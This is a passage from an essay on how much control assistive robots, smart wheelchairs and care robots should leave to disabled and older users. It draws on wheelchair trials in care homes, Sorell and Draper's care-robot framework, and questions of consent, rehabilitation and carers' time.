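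A wish to do everything unaided can be adaptive too, as it may have been for the popcorn maker who thought it cowardly to accept help. Disabled people often have to prove that they can cope, and some may learn to prefer struggling. Designers who question users' contentment with too little control should be equally ready to question their enthusiasm for a lot of it, and in both cases should let them try the alternative.

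### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems shouldn't treat preferences as their ultimate target. They call the usual approach "preferentist". It assumes that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise a numerical measure of value, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy its user's preferences, or some combination of everybody's.

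One of their objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no fixed rate of exchange between one value and another. Ruth may care about both dignity and dry clothes, yet have no fixed number of spills at which she would give up carrying her own cup. In that case, if an engineer asks her questions until the software produces a weight for control, the questions have led her to invent an answer rather than report one she already had.

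They don't reject preference learning altogether. In narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade their values against each other, and a limited system can safely learn those trade-offs. Helping with a cup at one lunch seems narrow enough, but managing Ruth's meals, letters and exercise for ten years is not, because her preferences will change over that time and the assistant will cause some of those changes.

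Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and negotiated by everyone affected. This proposal weakens the argument for deference that equates wellbeing with satisfied preferences, but not the arguments from rights and agency. Good human assistants let their employers make their own decisions, so a standard based on that role would still require a good deal of deference.

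Sorell and Draper note that a care robot can resemble several kinds of helper. A servant carries out orders, a nurse has her own ideas about how much help to give and when, and a paid companion falls somewhere between a servant and a friend. As a servant, Ruth's assistive arm should bring her the tea, but as a physiotherapist it should perhaps make her reach for it. Someone has to choose the arm's role, which is difficult. If everyone affected negotiated the choice, her family, care agency and insurer would also have a say in how she drinks, and they could outvote her.

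### Wheelchairs for people with cognitive impairment

The case for deference looks weakest when the user's judgement is impaired. Many care-home residents are too weak to push a manual wheelchair, and staff often refuse them a powered one because dementia makes it hard to judge distances, remember routes or control impulses, so they have to wait for someone to push them. Engineers have tried to solve this with wheelchairs that avoid collisions and give directions.

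Viswanathan, Little and colleagues report a small trial from 2011 in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*. A camera on the wheelchair detected obstacles, and the software stopped the chair and blocked any further movement towards them. A recorded voice told drivers when to turn. Six residents, aged 66 to 97, each drove through a maze of foam boards eight times with the system on and eight times with it off.

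| Resident's age | Collisions per run, system off | Collisions per run, system on | Metres driven, system off | Metres driven, system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 8.00 | 1.38 | 18.21 | 11.31 |
| 71 | 1.13 | 0 | 11.31 | 11.31 |
| 66 | 0.13 | 0 | 13.92 | 11.31 |
| 86 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 11.68 | 11.31 |
| 91 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 18.91 | 11.94 |
| 80 | 3.13 | 0.25 | 11.31 | 11.31 |

Everyone had fewer collisions with the system on. The residents aged 66, 86 and 91 didn't think they needed help avoiding collisions, and they had the three lowest collision rates without the system. The 71-year-old, who hit something about once a run, felt he did need the help. So at least four people with impaired cognition, or a history of it, had a fair idea of how well they drove. This modestly supports the best-judge argument in a group where many people would expect it to fail.

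Even so, the 91-year-old hit something once every two runs on average. That is her own business when the obstacles are foam boards. But the rights argument no longer supports her choice in a corridor full of frail people with walking frames, because the decision doesn't mainly affect her.

The distances are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the destination and counted the shortest route to it as the best. In a real care home, someone who takes a longer route may be lost, or may want to look out of the window. A system that always steers people back to the shortest route treats everyone who leaves it as lost.

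A later study asked residents what they preferred. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, recruited ten people aged 62 to 98 from three care homes in British Columbia. Five of them had already been refused a powered wheelchair. They tried three modes:

- Basic safety slowed the chair within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped it within 30.
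- Steering correction turned the chair away from obstacles while the user kept driving.
- Automatic mode drove the whole route, and the user could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher.

A researcher with a second joystick simulated the software. Participants were told this before each session but seem to have forgotten it, and several talked as if the chair were acting by itself.

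Everyone drove through five everyday situations, such as entering a lift and parking at a table, and ranked the modes after each one. That produced 50 comparisons between each pair of modes:

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

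Steering correction did significantly better than the other two modes. All 50 rankings came from the same ten people, so they amount to far fewer than 50 separate opinions. The researchers considered a fully manual mode too dangerous to include, so the study doesn't show how many residents would have refused all help.

Preferences varied with the situation. On an obstacle course, eight people preferred steering correction and two preferred automatic mode. In a long hallway, five preferred automatic mode and two preferred steering correction, though with ten people neither result was significant. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted to drive himself and use automatic mode only when his symptoms left him no choice. One woman would have used automatic mode all day. Another often fell asleep in it and worried that she would forget how to drive.

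These residents' reasons fitted their circumstances. Someone who can't judge the width of a doorway can still know that she wants to visit a friend and would like help with the door. Steering correction suits her because it makes up for the skill she lacks and leaves the other decisions to her. It also gives control to people who couldn't otherwise drive at all. Viswanathan and colleagues describe an earlier guided wheelchair that enabled five people with cerebral palsy or brain injuries to drive, none of whom could do so independently.

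One resident, who was often confused, wanted the chair to go where she told it, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. A designer could come very close to that with a chair that always stops before hitting someone but lets her choose how much other help to have. The compulsory stop would protect other people, so it wouldn't be purely paternalistic.

Article 12 points in the same direction. A care home can refuse to let someone drive into people without denying her legal capacity, just as a state can refuse a licence to someone who can't see. But if a safer chair would let her drive, the committee's emphasis on support suggests offering her one before taking away the joystick. Practice at the time of the 2011 trial was far from the committee's later position on consent. Residents could join the trial only with the written consent of a substitute decision-maker, whereas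 the 2016 study accepted either that or the resident's own consent.

*Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults*, a review of earlier trials in care homes, found that only two to six people had completed each one. Trials this small cannot show how often a collision-avoiding wheelchair would fail in a crowded dining room, which a care home would need to know before relying on it.

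### Care robots and the older person's choices

Sorell and Draper developed their ethical framework for Care-O-bot, a robot that moves around the home, fetches things and reminds people of appointments. Its intended users are frail older people who live alone and can make their own decisions. Sorell and Draper argue that the robot should promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority.

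Supporters of deferring to the user argue mainly that an older person is still an adult. If a 45-year-old may risk a few bruises to stay active, a 90-year-old should be allowed to as well, unless age has taken away the ability to decide. So a user who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to switch off a robot's reminders to use it. Supporters accept that a fall that would be minor at 45 can be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for interfering to stay high because almost anything a frail person does carries some risk.

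The framework also affects smaller decisions. If a bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask the user what to do next instead of calling her daughter. It shouldn't normally report on her to outsiders or let anyone in without permission. If she dislikes everyone who wants to visit, she may choose to be alone.

The arguments for deferring to the user leave some cases between minor and serious harm unsettled, such as whether a robot should help someone to smoke or drink too much. A neighbour who won't buy cigarettes for a housebound user is only declining to take part, because the user can ask someone else. But if the robot is the user's only way of getting anything from a shop, its refusal works like a ban that doesn't apply to people who can walk there. The more someone depends on a device, the stronger the case for it to fetch things that its designer disapproves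 of.

### Rehabilitation

In therapy, what someone wants today can conflict with what she wants for next month. Ruth may want to regain some strength in her arm and still ask the robot to pass her the cup every time. Sorell and Draper point out that physiotherapists coax, persuade and sometimes coerce patients into repeating movements they would rather avoid. A robot could do the same by refusing to fetch things Ruth can reach.

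The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that restricting someone's autonomy now can be justified because it can increase their autonomy later. Mill used it to argue against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The argument is much weaker for a reaching exercise, because Ruth could skip today's and start tomorrow. It also assumes that the exercises will work. If they probably won't, the robot denies her an easy drink with little prospect of helping her.

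Sorell and Draper suggest looking to what the user agreed to when the robot arrived. If Ruth asked it to make her reach for the cup each morning, it is following her own plan when it refuses to hand her the cup. The UN committee similarly supports advance planning, and says that the person should decide when her instructions take effect and when they stop. Ruth could therefore include exceptions, such as days when she is ill.

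An agreement like this binds her only if she was free to refuse it. Suppose a hospital offers her a robot that fetches, cleans and calls for help, on condition that it also makes her exercise. She may accept because she can't manage without the other help. Sorell and Draper see no objection to taking back a state-funded exercise device that isn't being used, but they recognise that removing a robot with several functions would take all of them away from the user. The hospital could avoid the problem by letting her turn off the exercises and keep the other functions.

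### Carers and funders

Ruth's choices also use other people's time and money. If, to use invented figures, steering adds 20 minutes to each of three meals a day and a caregiver has to stay in case she chokes, her preference takes an extra hour of the caregiver's time each day. A designer who made it safe for her to eat alone would remove this reason for limiting her control, because her steering would no longer take up anyone else's time or money.

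Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that older people should have less freedom to take risks the more they depend on others, and they place the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. But their view concerns people with moderate physical disabilities, and they say that the conflict between autonomy and high dependence doesn't arise in their project. It does arise for Ruth, who needs help with almost everything, so their conclusion can't settle what she owes her caregiver.

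A fairer approach might be to fix the amount of care Ruth can call on and let her decide how to use it. She could spend the extra hour steering the arm herself at meals, or let it feed her and go out with the caregiver instead. Her caregiver would still have a right to finish work on time, and her funder could set the budget without deciding how she eats.

Saving labour can work for or against the user. The University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025) links interest in care robots to a shortage of care workers and rising demand, and notes that some people may like having a robot help them wash and dress. It also reports concern that robots could replace human care or make relationships worse. One wheelchair user in British Columbia thought a smart chair would let him get around without asking short-staffed carers for help, which suited him and them. If a funder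 used the same labour savings to withdraw the carer from someone who wanted company, it would override her wishes in order to save money, even if it called the robot a gain for her independence.
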